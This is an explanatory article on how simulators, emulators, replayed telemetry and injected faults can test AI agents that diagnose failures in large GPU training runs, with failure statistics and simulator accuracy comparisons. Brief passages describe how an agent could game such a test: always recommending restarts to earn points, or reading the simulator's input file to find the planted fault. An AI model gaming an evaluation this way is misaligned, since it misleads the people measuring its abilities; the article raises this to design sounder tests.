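# Simulated clusters, replayed telemetry and fault injection as cheap tests of AI agents that diagnose large training runs

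## How a large training run fails and what a test of diagnosis must supply

To train a large language model, thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work together on one computation, usually for weeks or months. The GPUs sit in servers, or nodes, most of which hold four or eight, and a single faulty part can stop or slow the whole job. Finding that part takes skill and time. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks training runs at Amazon, cites a production platform where engineers needed an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a failure after someone had escalated it. Amazon and Meta have both begun to give some of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run tools and act on the results.

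Testing an agent that diagnoses large training runs realistically would take a large cluster with a real fault in it, which few people can afford. A cheaper stand-in may be a simulator that calculates how a job would behave, an emulator that runs real training code while imitating most of the GPUs, a small job with a deliberately injected fault, or a replayed record of a real failure. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) warns that feedback from a simulator or a recorded trace is only a proxy, so an action that scores well on it may still do badly on the deployed system. How much that matters for diagnosis depends on what goes wrong in real runs and how engineers find the cause.

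### How ranks divide the work, and why they wait

Engineers spread a model over many GPUs primarily because it does not fit on one. NVIDIA's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) calculates the memory needed to train Llama 3 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. The parameters take about 810 GB, the gradients (the corrections computed at each step) 1,620 GB, the optimizer's running statistics 4,860 GB and the intermediate results 5,575 GB. The total is nearly 13,000 GB, while each of the H100 GPUs on which Meta trained the model holds 80 GB.

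Each GPU normally has one worker process, called a rank, and there are four common ways to divide the labour among ranks:

- Data parallelism copies the model and gives each copy different training data. Before every update the copies sum their gradients, in a step called an all-reduce.
- Tensor parallelism cuts individual weight matrices into pieces, so that several ranks compute one layer together and combine their partial results.
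- Pipeline parallelism gives consecutive layers to different ranks, which pass results forward and gradients back.
- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. The experts sit on different ranks, and an all-to-all exchange carries the tokens there and back.

Large jobs combine these. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) gives the layout of Llama 3 405B as 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, which takes 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. Each rank belongs to a tensor group of 8, a pipeline of 16 and a data-parallel group of 128. A collective is a communication step that a whole group must join, such as an all-reduce, and the ranks that take part form a process group. NVIDIA's NCCL library carries out the collectives between GPUs.

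An all-reduce cannot finish until every rank in its group has joined, so the faster ranks wait for the slowest, and the slowest waits least. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta add up each rank's time in collectives and suspect the ranks with the lowest totals. In the Llama layout, a stuck rank first delays its 7 tensor partners, then the rest of its pipeline, and at the next gradient sum all the other ranks. By then all 16,384 ranks have much the same iteration time (the time one training step takes), so iteration time no longer helps to tell them apart.

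### Four kinds of trouble

A crash is the plainest kind of failure. A process exits with an error, and the launcher can usually identify which one, but the reason may still be obscure. Wen and colleagues describe an eight-node run of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash that ran out of memory in its first backward pass, the part of a step that computes gradients. Every rank in the last pipeline stage had requested hundreds of gigabytes at once, and no log line identified the operation responsible. The agent reproduced the error on a single node in about three minutes by training on long rows of text, then traced it to one operation in the attention code whose memory use grows faster than row length.

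In a hang, the job stops making progress without exiting. In the Amazon work, the first multi-node run of another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, never finished its first step. Every GPU looked busy, there was no log line to read, and one all-to-all was pending on a single rank.

A straggler is a slow rank or node that makes all the others wait. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 4,000 GPUs at Tencent whose iteration time rose from 4 seconds to more than 200. Attention layers, which involved no communication between ranks on that job, took 6 to 16 milliseconds on normal ranks and over 2,000 milliseconds on the ranks of two data-parallel copies of the model. Training returned to normal speed after the engineers removed the affected nodes.

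Numerical faults make a job compute something wrong without stopping it. One visible form is a loss spike, a sudden rise in the training loss, the measure of the model's prediction error. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to stretches of odd data, such as a single token repeated across the whole context. Faulty hardware can also be the cause, through silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong result that raises no error.

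Hangs and stragglers take up a disproportionate share of engineers' diagnosis time. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 91 interruptions over three months on a 1,000-GPU cluster at Ant Group. Slow or hung communication accounted for 35.2% of the interruptions and 58.8% of the time spent on diagnosis. Engineers also can't identify the cause from the symptom alone. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies one month of incidents on jobs of more than 2,000 GPUs. Infrastructure caused 21 of the 26 hangs and users' own code caused the other 5. Infrastructure also caused 21 of the 62 illegal memory accesses, and code caused the other 41.

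### What interrupts a job of 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues published a breakdown of 678 unexpected interruptions in a recurring Meta pre-training job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Category | Share | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 22.9% | 155 |
| PCIe device (cards attached to the server) | 18.0% | 122 |
| NCCL watchdog timeout | 9.0% | 61 |
| GPU that computes wrongly or fails | 7.4% | 50 |
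| Bug in the software | 7.1% | 48 |
| Maintenance of the server | 6.2% | 42 |
| Operating-system kernel fault | 5.8% | 39 |
| Reboot | 5.6% | 38 |
| Numerical error or SDC | 5.5% | 37 |
| Network switch or cable | 5.3% | 36 |
| Solid-state drive | 4.4% | 30 |
| Other and unknown | 2.9% | 20 |

The rate was 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a cluster of about 4,000 servers with eight GPUs each would have about nine interruptions a day, or one every two and a half hours. For 100,000 GPUs, the same engineers estimate a failure every 18 minutes, which is much more often than scaling the rate in proportion would give.

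The paper attributes 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The table rows that plainly name a hardware part, together with silent data corruption, add up to only about 65%, so the 78% must include other rows, perhaps reboots and host maintenance. Most categories name a component, but "NCCL watchdog timeout" is a symptom with several possible causes. Because the table counts interruptions, a straggler that slows the job for a week without stopping it may not appear.

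For a test designer, how often a failure occurs is a poor guide to how hard it is to diagnose. Meta's automation handled many of the common hardware failures by itself. But the 37 numerical cases, which were traced to seven machines, took from several hours to several days per investigation.

### From a timeout to the rank at fault

The error message from a watchdog timeout gives an engineer little help in finding the cause. NCCL has no built-in check that all ranks have called the same collective, so a mismatch leaves GPUs waiting indefinitely. PyTorch, the framework used for much of this training, therefore has a watchdog thread that polls the outstanding collectives and raises an exception when one exceeds a time limit, ten minutes by default. The message contains the type of collective, its sequence number, the size of its data and the elapsed time. The stack trace that follows lists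 the functions running in the watchdog thread, so it is useless for diagnosis.

PyTorch's March 2026 blog post *Flight Recorder*, on the tool of that name, notes that the first rank to report a timeout is rarely the one that caused it. This is because a rank can time out only in a collective it has issued, and the rank at fault often hasn't issued it yet.

PyTorch's Flight Recorder keeps a short rolling record in each rank's CPU memory. For every collective, it stores the type, the size and format of the data, the sequence number within the process group, the call stack of the training code, and whether the collective is not yet scheduled, scheduled by the CPU, started on the GPU, or completed. When a timeout occurs, PyTorch broadcasts a signal over a separate channel so that even a stuck rank writes out its record. A program called fr_trace then lines up the records and lists the mismatches,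 using the rule that the *i*-th collective issued by one rank must match the *i*-th issued by every other rank in the process group.

Meta engineers now have an agent take it from there. In the example that Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026), in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, work through, a job dies with a timeout in an all-reduce. The agent goes through these steps:

1. It groups the ranks by their last recorded progress. Most are waiting at all-reduce number 812, a handful are still at 811, and one has issued no collective recently, while its CPU stack shows it in a different phase of the training step.
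2. That leaves two explanations. The odd rank may be stuck on its CPU, for instance while loading data, or it may have taken a different path through the code. The agent walks back through the sequence to the earliest disagreement. Up to step *t* all ranks match; at step *t* + 1 the odd one leaves early and never reaches the gradient sum.
3. It reads the training code around that point and finds a condition that can differ between ranks, such as an exception that one rank catches and handles locally.
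4. It proposes two or three narrow checks, for example an assertion that all ranks have made the same decision. An occasional timeout then becomes an immediate failure with a clear message.

The fix is to make the ranks agree on the decision before any of them acts. Liu and colleagues present this as a generic case that resembles frequent incidents. It is good evidence of what the job involves, but they give no success rate for the agent, so it doesn't show how well agents do the job.

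At Meta, the cause is usually in the code, as it is here. The PyTorch post attributes more than 60% of watchdog timeouts in each of four training frameworks to CPU-side problems, such as stalls and diverging code paths, and 20 to 30% to network or hardware problems. Three of those four frameworks train recommendation systems, though, and a large majority of ByteDance's 26 hangs came from network or hardware problems. A test whose mix of faults comes from one company's fleet may not suit another's.

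### Detecting, locating, explaining and repairing

The timeout example combines four tasks that a test should score separately. Detecting a fault means determining that the job is unhealthy, which the watchdog did. Locating it means identifying the rank, node or link that someone should act on. Explaining it means giving the reason, here the locally handled exception. Repairing it means getting the run going again and keeping it going.

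In practice, engineers often restart a failed job before they know what caused the failure. When a ByteDance job hung during an evaluation step, the company's system compared stack traces across ranks, narrowed the fault to six machines that shared a pipeline, replaced all six and restarted the job. The engineers then needed several days of stress tests to learn that two of the six had defective GPU cores. Wan and colleagues defend restarting first by arguing that idle GPUs cost more than a few wrongly evicted machines, which seems right for production.

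Recovery alone is an unreliable measure of diagnosis. Across 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, 22.7% of failures were resolved by trying again after the standard checks had found nothing. An agent that always recommended a restart could therefore earn a fair number of points without diagnosing anything. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in ordinary cloud software by scoring where the fault is, what type it is, and whether the agent's reasoning rests on relevant evidence. The same three criteria apply to training runs with little change.

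### Five requirements for a test

The cases above imply that any test of diagnosis must supply a realistic symptom, evidence that the agent can probe, distracting noise, a known cause and a repeatable start.

The test should start with the symptom an engineer would see, which is usually one that many ranks share, such as a generic timeout on a healthy rank or a simultaneous rise in iteration time on every rank. If it starts with an error that names the faulty rank, the agent doesn't have to locate the fault. The test also needs enough ranks to make locating the fault difficult, because it is easy to see which of four ranks is missing from a collective but much harder with thousands of ranks in overlapping process groups.

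A probe is any action that gets the agent more evidence, such as querying a log or running a network test. Some evidence does not exist until a probe produces it. In another of the Tencent cases, on about 500 GPUs, the iteration time was steady but throughput stayed below what the engineers expected. They compared communication times across ranks, ran an NCCL test on the suspect nodes and found faulty PCIe links in two machines. Probes can also disturb the run they measure. Zhou and colleagues found that PyTorch's profiler lengthened iterations by 20 to 44%. With NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler left on, an 8-GPU run produced invalid numbers at its tenth iteration and a 32-GPU run hung, and neither happened without it. A test whose probes add no overhead and never disturb the run is easier than the real task.

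Real telemetry (the logs, metrics, traces and profiles that a job and its hardware emit) contains many accurate but irrelevant signals. On a Tencent job of about 10,000 GPUs, iteration time rose from 30 seconds to over 90. Monitoring showed a "server port down" event on one affected node, and the operators scheduled a network repair. But the slowdown was confined to pure computation on eight ranks, and replacing the nodes fixed it. Noise can also hide a fault. On a job that trained on images of varying shape, one rank's backward computation took about 1.9 times as long as that of its peers, but no automatic alarm went off because ordinary variation on such jobs reaches a factor of two to three. An agent that has only seen clean telemetry with one anomaly has not had to choose between a plausible wrong answer and the right one.

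A diagnosis can only be scored against a known cause, or ground truth, and real incidents often lack one. NVIDIA's engineers studied a divergence in the pre-training of Nemotron 3 Ultra at length but list its cause as undetermined (*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026)). The cause also has to be known at the level of detail the test scores. If training recovers after someone removes a node, that is evidence that the fault was at that node, but it doesn't establish whether the GPU, the cable or the driver was to blame. Partly for this reason, Salpekar and colleagues injected failures themselves to measure the accuracy of Meta's diagnosis tool.

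Finally, different agents, or repeated attempts by the same agent, must start from the same state. A language model may answer differently each time, so a tester learns little from one attempt at one incident. Repeating an incident from the same state is hard in production, because operators restart a broken job as soon as they can and some faults can't be reproduced on demand. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the machines behind one intermittent GPU error. Waiting for comparable failures on a large cluster would be slow and expensive.

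No single source of incidents easily meets all five requirements. A natural failure on a production cluster has a realistic symptom, real evidence and plenty of noise, but it happens only once and nobody knows its cause at the outset. A tester who plants a fault in a small job knows the cause and can repeat the fault on demand, but the symptom and noise may be much more limited than in a job with thousands of ranks.

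## Simulators that calculate a cluster's timing

A training simulator can represent thousands of ranks on an ordinary server because it runs none of the training code on GPUs. It calculates how long one training step would take from descriptions of the model, the parallel layout and the cluster. Engineers mostly use simulators to choose a layout before they commit a cluster to it. A tester could instead change a single number in the description, such as the bandwidth of one link, and give an agent the resulting timings as the symptom to diagnose.

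### From a model to an iteration time

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LM-SimBench*, divide the calculation into five stages. Llama 3 405B would go through them like this:

1. Compile the model. The simulator cuts the weight matrices into 8 pieces, spreads the layers over 16 pipeline stages and makes 128 copies of the whole.
2. Assign devices. Each piece goes to a GPU, which also fixes the process groups. If the 8 ranks of a tensor group share a node, their collectives use the fast links inside it, while the gradient sums have to cross the network.
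3. Build the execution graph. This lists every computation and communication step, and records which steps must finish before another can start.
4. Price each operation. The simulator estimates how long each step takes from the sizes of its inputs, the number of ranks involved and the speed of the hardware.
5. Add up the schedule. Starting from the prices and the dependencies, the simulator works out when each operation can begin and when the last one ends.

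Operations overlap and ranks wait for one another, so the iteration time differs from the sum of the times of the individual operations. Suppose a training step sends 8 small batches through a pipeline with 4 stages, and each batch occupies each stage for a time *t*. The fourth stage waits 3*t* for its first batch, so the step takes 11*t* rather than 8*t*. Engineers call this idle time a pipeline bubble.

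Simulators differ in how much of this they represent. Calculon uses formulas and reduces a training step to phases such as the forward pass, the backward pass and communication. This is fast, but Dong and colleagues warn that such models may miss overlap and waiting. vTrain builds a graph of individual operations. To simulate a straggler, a tester also needs a graph that represents each rank separately. A simulator that models one typical rank and assumes the others behave the same can't slow down just one.

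### Formulas, measurements and packets

The easiest way to estimate how long a computation will take is to use a formula. The roofline model, for example, divides the amount of arithmetic by the processor's speed, divides the bytes moved by the memory's bandwidth, and takes the longer of the two times. It needs no access to the hardware, but it can be far off for heavily optimized code. *Charon* (2026) describes a simulator from ByteDance whose roofline formula had an average error of 31.84% on FlashAttention-3, a fast attention routine. A small statistical model trained on earlier measurements had an error of 2.22%. Charon uses a measured or predicted time when it has one and the formula otherwise.

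Profiling replaces the formula with times measured on real hardware. *ATLAHS* (Shen, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) records an entire training job. Its simulator treats the gap between two NCCL operations as computation of fixed length, then breaks each collective into the individual sends and receives that NCCL would make. This reproduces the order of events in a real job, but someone has to run that job first. Its largest published AI traces come from 256 GPUs.

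Most simulators estimate communication time as a fixed delay plus the time needed to send the data at the link's bandwidth. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (Svedas, Watson and colleagues, 2025) points out that this approach often overlooks congestion and the network's topology. Packet-level simulators instead follow individual packets through switches and queues. ASTRA-sim, a widely used training simulator, and Alibaba's SimAI can both use a packet-level simulator called NS-3 to model communication.

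ATLAHS can simulate the same trace by message or by packet. For a Llama 7B job on a network with ample capacity, the two methods agreed to within 1%. When Shen and colleagues cut the capacity of the uplinks between switches to a quarter, the results differed by over 120%, because only the packet-level simulation modelled the uplinks, which became congested and dropped packets. Packet-level simulation is also slower, taking 180 seconds rather than 5.5 for a four-node job and about 85 minutes rather than 4 for a 32-node job.

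So a tester who wants to simulate a network fault has to check that the simulator includes the part meant to fail. When it simulates packets, ATLAHS can also produce a slowdown with no broken parts. When a Llama job shared the cut-down network with a scientific program, scattering the two jobs' nodes at random made the Llama job 36% slower than keeping each job's nodes together. This would be a good test for a diagnostic agent, because replacing any one node would not help.

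### One slow link in a ring of 1,024 GPUs

A ring all-reduce is simple enough to price by hand. Each of *N* ranks cuts its data, of size *S*, into *N* chunks. For *N* − 1 steps, every rank passes a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Another *N* − 1 steps carry the finished sums around to everyone. If each step has a fixed delay *a* and each link has bandwidth *B*, the total time is

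T = 2(N − 1)a + 2((N − 1)/N)(S/B)

An all-reduce of 1 GB of data across 1,024 ranks takes about 50 ms if the links run at 50 GB/s and each step has a delay of 5 microseconds. Moving the data takes about 40 ms, and the delays add up to 2 × 1,023 × 5 microseconds, or about 10 ms.

Now halve the bandwidth of one link. Nearly 2 GB has to pass over every link in the ring, so the slow one needs about 80 ms for its share. Every rank depends on chunks that have crossed it, and the all-reduce takes about 90 ms for all 1,024 ranks. (The formula treats the ring as moving in lockstep. Real ranks can run slightly ahead of one another.)

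The 90 ms gives no clue to which of the 1,024 links is slow, or even that a link is slow. Several other faults would produce the same number:

- All the links run at half speed, perhaps because of a wrong network setting.
- The bandwidth is normal, but the delay per step has risen from 5 to about 24.5 microseconds.
- One rank reaches the all-reduce 40 ms late, and the other 1,023 count the wait as communication time.

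An agent needs probes to tell these causes apart. It can repeat the all-reduce with 1 MB of data, which takes about 10 ms if bandwidth is the problem and 50 ms if delay is. A late rank would not show up in a stand-alone network test, because the test runs without the training code that made the rank late. If the fault is in one rank's own connection to the network, the agent can then test each half of the ranks separately, 512 at a time. The healthy half takes 45 ms and the other half 85 ms. If the agent keeps splitting the slower half, it reaches a single rank after ten halvings in total.

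A simulator can produce results for all these probes, because each one only requires another timing calculation. This gives the agent a real diagnostic task at a scale that few testers could rent. For the test to work, the agent must have only the information it would have on a real cluster. If it can read the simulator's input file or utilization figures for every link, it can find the fault immediately.

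### Accuracy on healthy clusters

Developers usually report errors of a few per cent for their own simulators. Results from other teams vary much more. Svedas and colleagues collected the developers' figures below.

| Simulator | Developers' own error | Result from another team |
|---|---|---|
| SimAI | 1.9% | 77.2% on mixture-of-experts models (Jia and colleagues) |
| Calculon | 3.65% | 8.88% on a small model, 34.3% on a larger one (Dong and colleagues) |
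| vTrain | 14% | 1.86% on the same small model, after calibration (Dong and colleagues) |
| ASTRA-sim | 5% | ran successfully on only two configurations (Shen and colleagues) |

*A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Jia, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested SimAI on mixture-of-experts models of 235 billion parameters and more. SimAI always predicted too short an iteration, on average less than a quarter of the measured time. Its developers had validated it on GPT-3 and Llama 3, which are not mixture-of-experts models, using clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs. The paper presents PrismLLM, an emulator that competes with simulators, but two of the researchers had also worked on SimAI, so the errors are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the tool.

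Jia and colleagues attribute the error to SimAI's workload files, which leave out pipeline bubbles and the extra work of choosing experts and moving tokens to and from them. Bubbles can't account for most of the error, because in the four layouts the team used, they would take up at most about a third of the iteration in a balanced pipeline. The rest must come from the missing expert operations or from something the paper doesn't mention. SimAI's accuracy on one kind of model was a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

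Dong and colleagues compared Calculon with vTrain on Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model, running on one machine with Huawei's Ascend chips. Of ten test configurations, they could use only the six for which both simulators gave valid predictions. The comparison was uneven because vTrain had measurements from ten other configurations on the same hardware, while Calculon worked from formulas. Both simulators still identified the fastest configuration. vTrain's accuracy depended heavily on which measurements it had. Its error on a set of eight configurations was 11.77% with six measurements that covered only tensor parallelism, and 2.08% with ten that also covered data and pipeline parallelism.

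Calculon's 34.3% error came from a 32-billion-parameter model on several nodes, where it predicted 74 seconds per iteration and the measured time was 112 seconds. Part of the error may have arisen because Calculon did not support the model's type of attention, so the team had to substitute another.

vTrain was the more accurate of the two simulators, but its estimate of non-overlapped communication, the time ranks spend communicating with no computation to hide it, had an error of 136% on a scale that stops at 200%. That estimate was off by an average of 8.7 seconds per iteration, while the total iteration time was off by only 0.2 seconds. For diagnosis, this is the most worrying result in the comparison, because an agent that compared communication times across ranks, as the Tencent engineers did to find their faulty PCIe links, would have badly wrong numbers even though the total looked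 right.

Shen and colleagues, who developed ATLAHS, compared it with a February 2025 version of ASTRA-sim. ATLAHS stayed within 5% of the measured time on every configuration and was more accurate than ASTRA-sim on the two that ASTRA-sim completed. ASTRA-sim stopped with errors on the others, and Shen and colleagues suspect this is because its support for real traces was mostly limited to data parallelism.

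ByteDance's engineers likewise compared their simulator, Charon, with ASTRA-sim and SimAI, after fixing small bugs in the other two and recalibrating them, and found Charon the most accurate. They report a maximum error of 5.35% overall, and 3.74% for training on clusters of up to nearly ten thousand GPUs, much larger than the clusters used to test most simulators. Svedas and colleagues call validation at scale a key weakness of the field, because most developers check a few nodes or compare with published results, then assume their simulators are also accurate at larger scales.

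#### Calibration and compensating errors

A simulator also has settings that hardware manuals don't list, such as the software delay before each send. *CALIPER* (Lahmer, Seibel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these settings matter on up to 64 A100 GPUs at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, simulating single collectives rather than whole training steps. With settings chosen by hand, the average error inside one node was between 23.5% and 39.0%, depending on the collective. After the settings were fitted to some of the all-reduce measurements, the error fell to about 1%, including for two other collectives not used in the fit. For all-reduces across nodes, it ranged from 4.8% on 8 GPUs to 1.3% on 64.

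The fitted delay was 5.4 microseconds per send inside a node and 18.3 between nodes. If every step in the 1,024-GPU ring above had the longer delay, a healthy all-reduce would take about 77 ms instead of 50. A tester who guessed the delay could easily give an agent a fault whose effect is smaller than the simulator's error.

Calibration has the same ambiguity as diagnosis. On a few GPUs, a long start-up time with a short delay per send can fit the measurements as well as a short start-up time with a long delay. Lahmer and colleagues therefore used 64 GPUs, where a ring all-reduce incurs the delay 126 times, compared with 6 times on 4 GPUs. They caution that even a good fit may come from errors that cancel out.

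A timing error that affects all ranks equally does little harm if the agent's job is to find the rank that differs. It matters more that the simulator correctly predicts which ranks wait because of a fault, for how long, and in which collectives. None of these comparisons tested this by slowing down a real GPU or link.

### Simulators with failures in them

*RAPID-LLM* (2025) comes closest to a timing simulator for faults. It models congestion on each link, slowed or failed links, and the rerouting that follows, so it could generate many versions of the slow-link problem on networks more complicated than a ring. The paper validates its predictions against measurements from real deployments, but it presents link faults separately, among its case studies.

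Other failure simulators work on a longer timescale. *SPARe* (2026), which proposes a way to keep training through failures on more than 100,000 GPUs, simulates failed all-reduces, failure detection, checkpoints and restarts. It uses SimGrid, a general toolkit for simulating distributed systems, rather than ASTRA-sim or Calculon, which it describes as better suited to questions about throughput and layout. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) models hardware failure with five parameters, including the average time between interruptions per chip and the time a failed chip needs to return. It then calculates goodput, the percentage of cluster time spent on useful training steps.

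These simulations are a sensible way to compare recovery schemes, but they give an agent nothing to diagnose. In SPARe's simulation, detecting the failure is one of the scripted events. A goodput of 80%, for example, doesn't show which chip failed or why.

### What an agent would have to work with

Of the five requirements, a timing simulator best meets the known cause and the repeatable start, because the tester sets the fault and can give every agent exactly the same one. The symptom can also be realistic for a straggler or a slow link, since the delay spreads through thousands of ranks along the graph.

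Timing simulators provide much less evidence for diagnosing hangs. Many watchdog timeouts begin on the CPU side, and a timing simulator has no training code in which one rank could stall or take a different path. The tester could stop the simulated job by deleting one rank's all-reduce from the graph, but this would produce no NCCL error, call stack or Flight Recorder file. The tester would have to write all of these, so the agent would be diagnosing the tester's idea of a hang. Svedas and colleagues found that most descriptions of training jobs for simulators also omit or oversimplify data loading, checkpointing, storage and fault recovery, where some real problems begin.

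Besides totals, Charon can produce traces in the style of the PyTorch Profiler, including timelines across many GPUs, which an agent could search with the usual tools. However, the timings in these traces vary less than real ones. In one test on Qwen3-8B, the measured times of four communication steps ranged from 13,130 to 14,500 microseconds, while Charon gave 12,980 for all four. Its developers say it doesn't model network jitter, changing congestion or other random variation. A fault added to such a trace would be easy to spot because it would be the only deviation. The tester could add noise, but would have to decide how much and what kind. The amount matters because ordinary variation on the Tencent image-training job was large enough to hide a rank running at about half speed.

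The tester also has to think of the fault first. Jia and colleagues describe a job at Alibaba whose iterations took 6.38 seconds instead of the expected 5.63 because a node had overheated and its GPUs had cut their clock speed to 900 MHz. Once somebody knows this, a simulator can imitate the delay by lengthening that node's computations. It would not have produced the overheating by itself, and it has no temperature or clock reading for the agent to find. Jia and colleagues regard thermal throttling and work scheduling inside a GPU as too opaque to model accurately, and argue that reproducing such behaviour requires running real code on real hardware.

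## Running a thousand-GPU job on a few machines

The main advantage of an emulator over a simulator is that it runs real training code, which can fail in ways the tester never thought of and which an agent can examine with ordinary debuggers and profilers. But each emulator runs only part of the job for real. PyTorch's fake process group runs one rank without any communication. Phantora runs the Python code of every rank but skips nearly all the GPU computation. RankLens runs one rank in full and plays back what the others sent. PrismLLM runs a few ranks in full, and they exchange real messages with recordings of the rest. An agent can diagnose a fault only if the fault is in the part that really runs or is visible from it.

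### One rank without partners

PyTorch programs issue their collectives through a process group, which normally passes them to NCCL. PyTorch's *fake_pg.py* adds a backend called "fake" that does no communication. The tester starts one process and configures it as, for example, rank 0 of 16,384. The training code then splits the model and creates its process groups as it would in the full job, and computes this one rank's share. Calls to all-reduce return immediately without adding anything up. According to a comment in the file, every collective gives a wrong result. This is intentional, because there are no other ranks to contribute data.

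This is enough to catch mistakes that don't depend on the computed values, such as a layer that receives a slice of the wrong shape. TorchTitan is a PyTorch framework for training large models, and torchtitan_npu is a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. Its launch script, *run_train.sh*, offers the fake backend as a dry run for checking a configuration without any accelerators. *SPMD types in TorchTitan* (Pawakapan, 2026) describes a stricter check. The programmer declares how each tensor is spread over the ranks, for example as slices or as partial sums that still need adding, and a type checker verifies that each collective suits its input. With fake process groups, the checker can examine a multi-GPU layout on a single device.

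The fake backend also catches some memory errors. If the process runs on a GPU, it holds its real share of the parameters and intermediate results, so a layout that is much too big will run out of memory. But the fake backend doesn't allocate the memory that NCCL would use. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which describes Meta's modified version of NCCL, reports that ordinary NCCL took about 10 GB per GPU in early experiments with Llama 4, an eighth of an H100's memory. A job that fits under the fake backend with 5 GB to spare could still fail on the cluster.

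An agent can't diagnose a hang this way, because an all-reduce returns even if another rank in the real job would never have called it. It can't diagnose a straggler either, because the rank never waits for other ranks. The values the rank computes are also wrong from the first collective onwards, so a loss spike wouldn't be evidence of a fault in the real job.

Fake process groups are easy to confuse with fake tensors, which PyTorch developed separately. A fake tensor has a shape, a data type and a device but no contents, so PyTorch works out only the shape of each result and avoids the arithmetic and storage. A fake process group removes the communication between processes, but the arithmetic still runs. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites TorchSim, which combines the two to estimate run time and memory.

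PyTorch's *LocalTensor Tutorial* (2026) describes a debugging tool that uses the fake backend but still computes correct sums. A LocalTensor holds every rank's piece of the data in one process, and PyTorch applies each operation to every piece. If three ranks hold 1, 5 and 9, an all-reduce gives each of them 15. A tester can change one rank's piece and see how the error spreads. If the 5 becomes NaN ("not a number", the marker for an invalid result), the all-reduce gives all three ranks NaN. Because one process runs every step for all the ranks, no rank can fall behind or miss a collective. The tutorial also warns of significant overhead, so the tool is better suited to studying a single faulty layer than a thousand-rank job.

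### Phantora: every rank's code and almost no arithmetic

*Phantora* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs every rank of the job in the ordinary training framework. Each GPU server is represented by a container, which runs the usual Python process for each of that server's ranks. The user supplies the training script, with about six extra lines, and a description of the network. Phantora replaces NCCL and the CUDA runtime, the library through which programs control an NVIDIA GPU.

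When a rank launches a computation, Phantora looks up how long that operation takes on tensors of that shape. It measures the operation once, on the one real GPU it needs, and reuses the measurement for every rank. When a rank calls a collective, Phantora waits until all the ranks in the group have called it, then calculates the transfer time with a network simulator that divides each link's bandwidth among the transfers using it. Each rank has a virtual clock, which Phantora moves forward by the measured or calculated time.

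The ranks run at their own pace on the host, so events can reach the simulator in the wrong order. Suppose rank 0 starts a transfer at 10 ms of virtual time and the simulator calculates that it will finish at 20 ms. Rank 1's process, which is running behind, then starts a transfer over the same link at 15 ms. The simulator goes back to 15 ms, halves the bandwidth of rank 0's transfer from that point, moves its finish to 25 ms, and corrects everything that depended on the old time. Qin and colleagues' simulator can make these corrections because the length of an operation doesn't normally change which operation the program runs next. A watchdog timeout is an exception, because it is triggered by a long wait, and it is one of the faults a tester would most like to include.

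Under Phantora, the training framework prints the same log lines as on a real cluster, apart from the losses, and Phantora can export a timeline of each rank's operations. An agent would therefore have realistic material to search. With 32 CPU cores, Phantora takes about a minute to emulate one training step on 240 GPUs, and beyond 100 GPUs the time grows in proportion to the number of GPUs. If that trend continued, a step on 1,000 GPUs would take a little over four minutes.

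#### How accurate it is

Qin and colleagues compared Phantora's throughput estimates with figures that TorchTitan's developers had published for up to 128 GPUs. The average error was 2.9% and the largest was 8.5%. When Qin and colleagues compared the estimates with measurements on four GPUs of their own, the average error was 3.7% and the largest was 5.3%.

Jia and colleagues, who developed the rival PrismLLM, found much larger errors when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs. Phantora was 12% off in typical cases and up to 64% off with short sequences, which give the GPUs less to do, so CPU work takes up more of each iteration. According to Jia and colleagues, Phantora leaves out Python interpreter delays by default because they are hard to measure when so many processes compete for the same CPU. But according to the Phantora paper, the system counts the CPU time each process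 uses and has an option to ignore it. A difference in settings might explain part of the gap, but until someone repeats the comparison, a tester should be wary of Phantora's timings for jobs that keep the CPU busy.

#### Which faults survive

Phantora is well suited to reproducing memory errors. It tracks how much memory each rank has allocated and returns CUDA's normal out-of-memory error when the total exceeds a limit the user sets. PyTorch's own memory allocator runs as usual, so the total includes memory lost to fragmentation.

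Simulating a hang should also work, at least in part. If a bug makes one rank skip an all-reduce, the simulator will wait for that rank indefinitely, and the agent could read each rank's call stack because every rank has a real Python process. The other two emulators that work at this scale don't have these processes. They would make the simulator suitable for testing agents on the CPU-side stalls and diverging code paths that cause most of Meta's watchdog timeouts. However, Qin and colleagues don't report such a test, and it isn't clear how the watchdog would behave in virtual time.

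A straggler is harder to simulate because Phantora treats all GPUs as identical and uses the same measured time for an operation on every rank. A tester would have to modify Phantora to slow down one GPU. A slow link looks easier, because the network description includes the bandwidth of switch ports.

Phantora cannot reproduce numerical faults because its GPU memory contains junk values. Users of Megatron, NVIDIA's training framework, must turn off gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each update) because it takes a square root that may fail on junk. Phantora also assumes that a mixture-of-experts model spreads tokens evenly across its experts, which removes one common source of imbalance.

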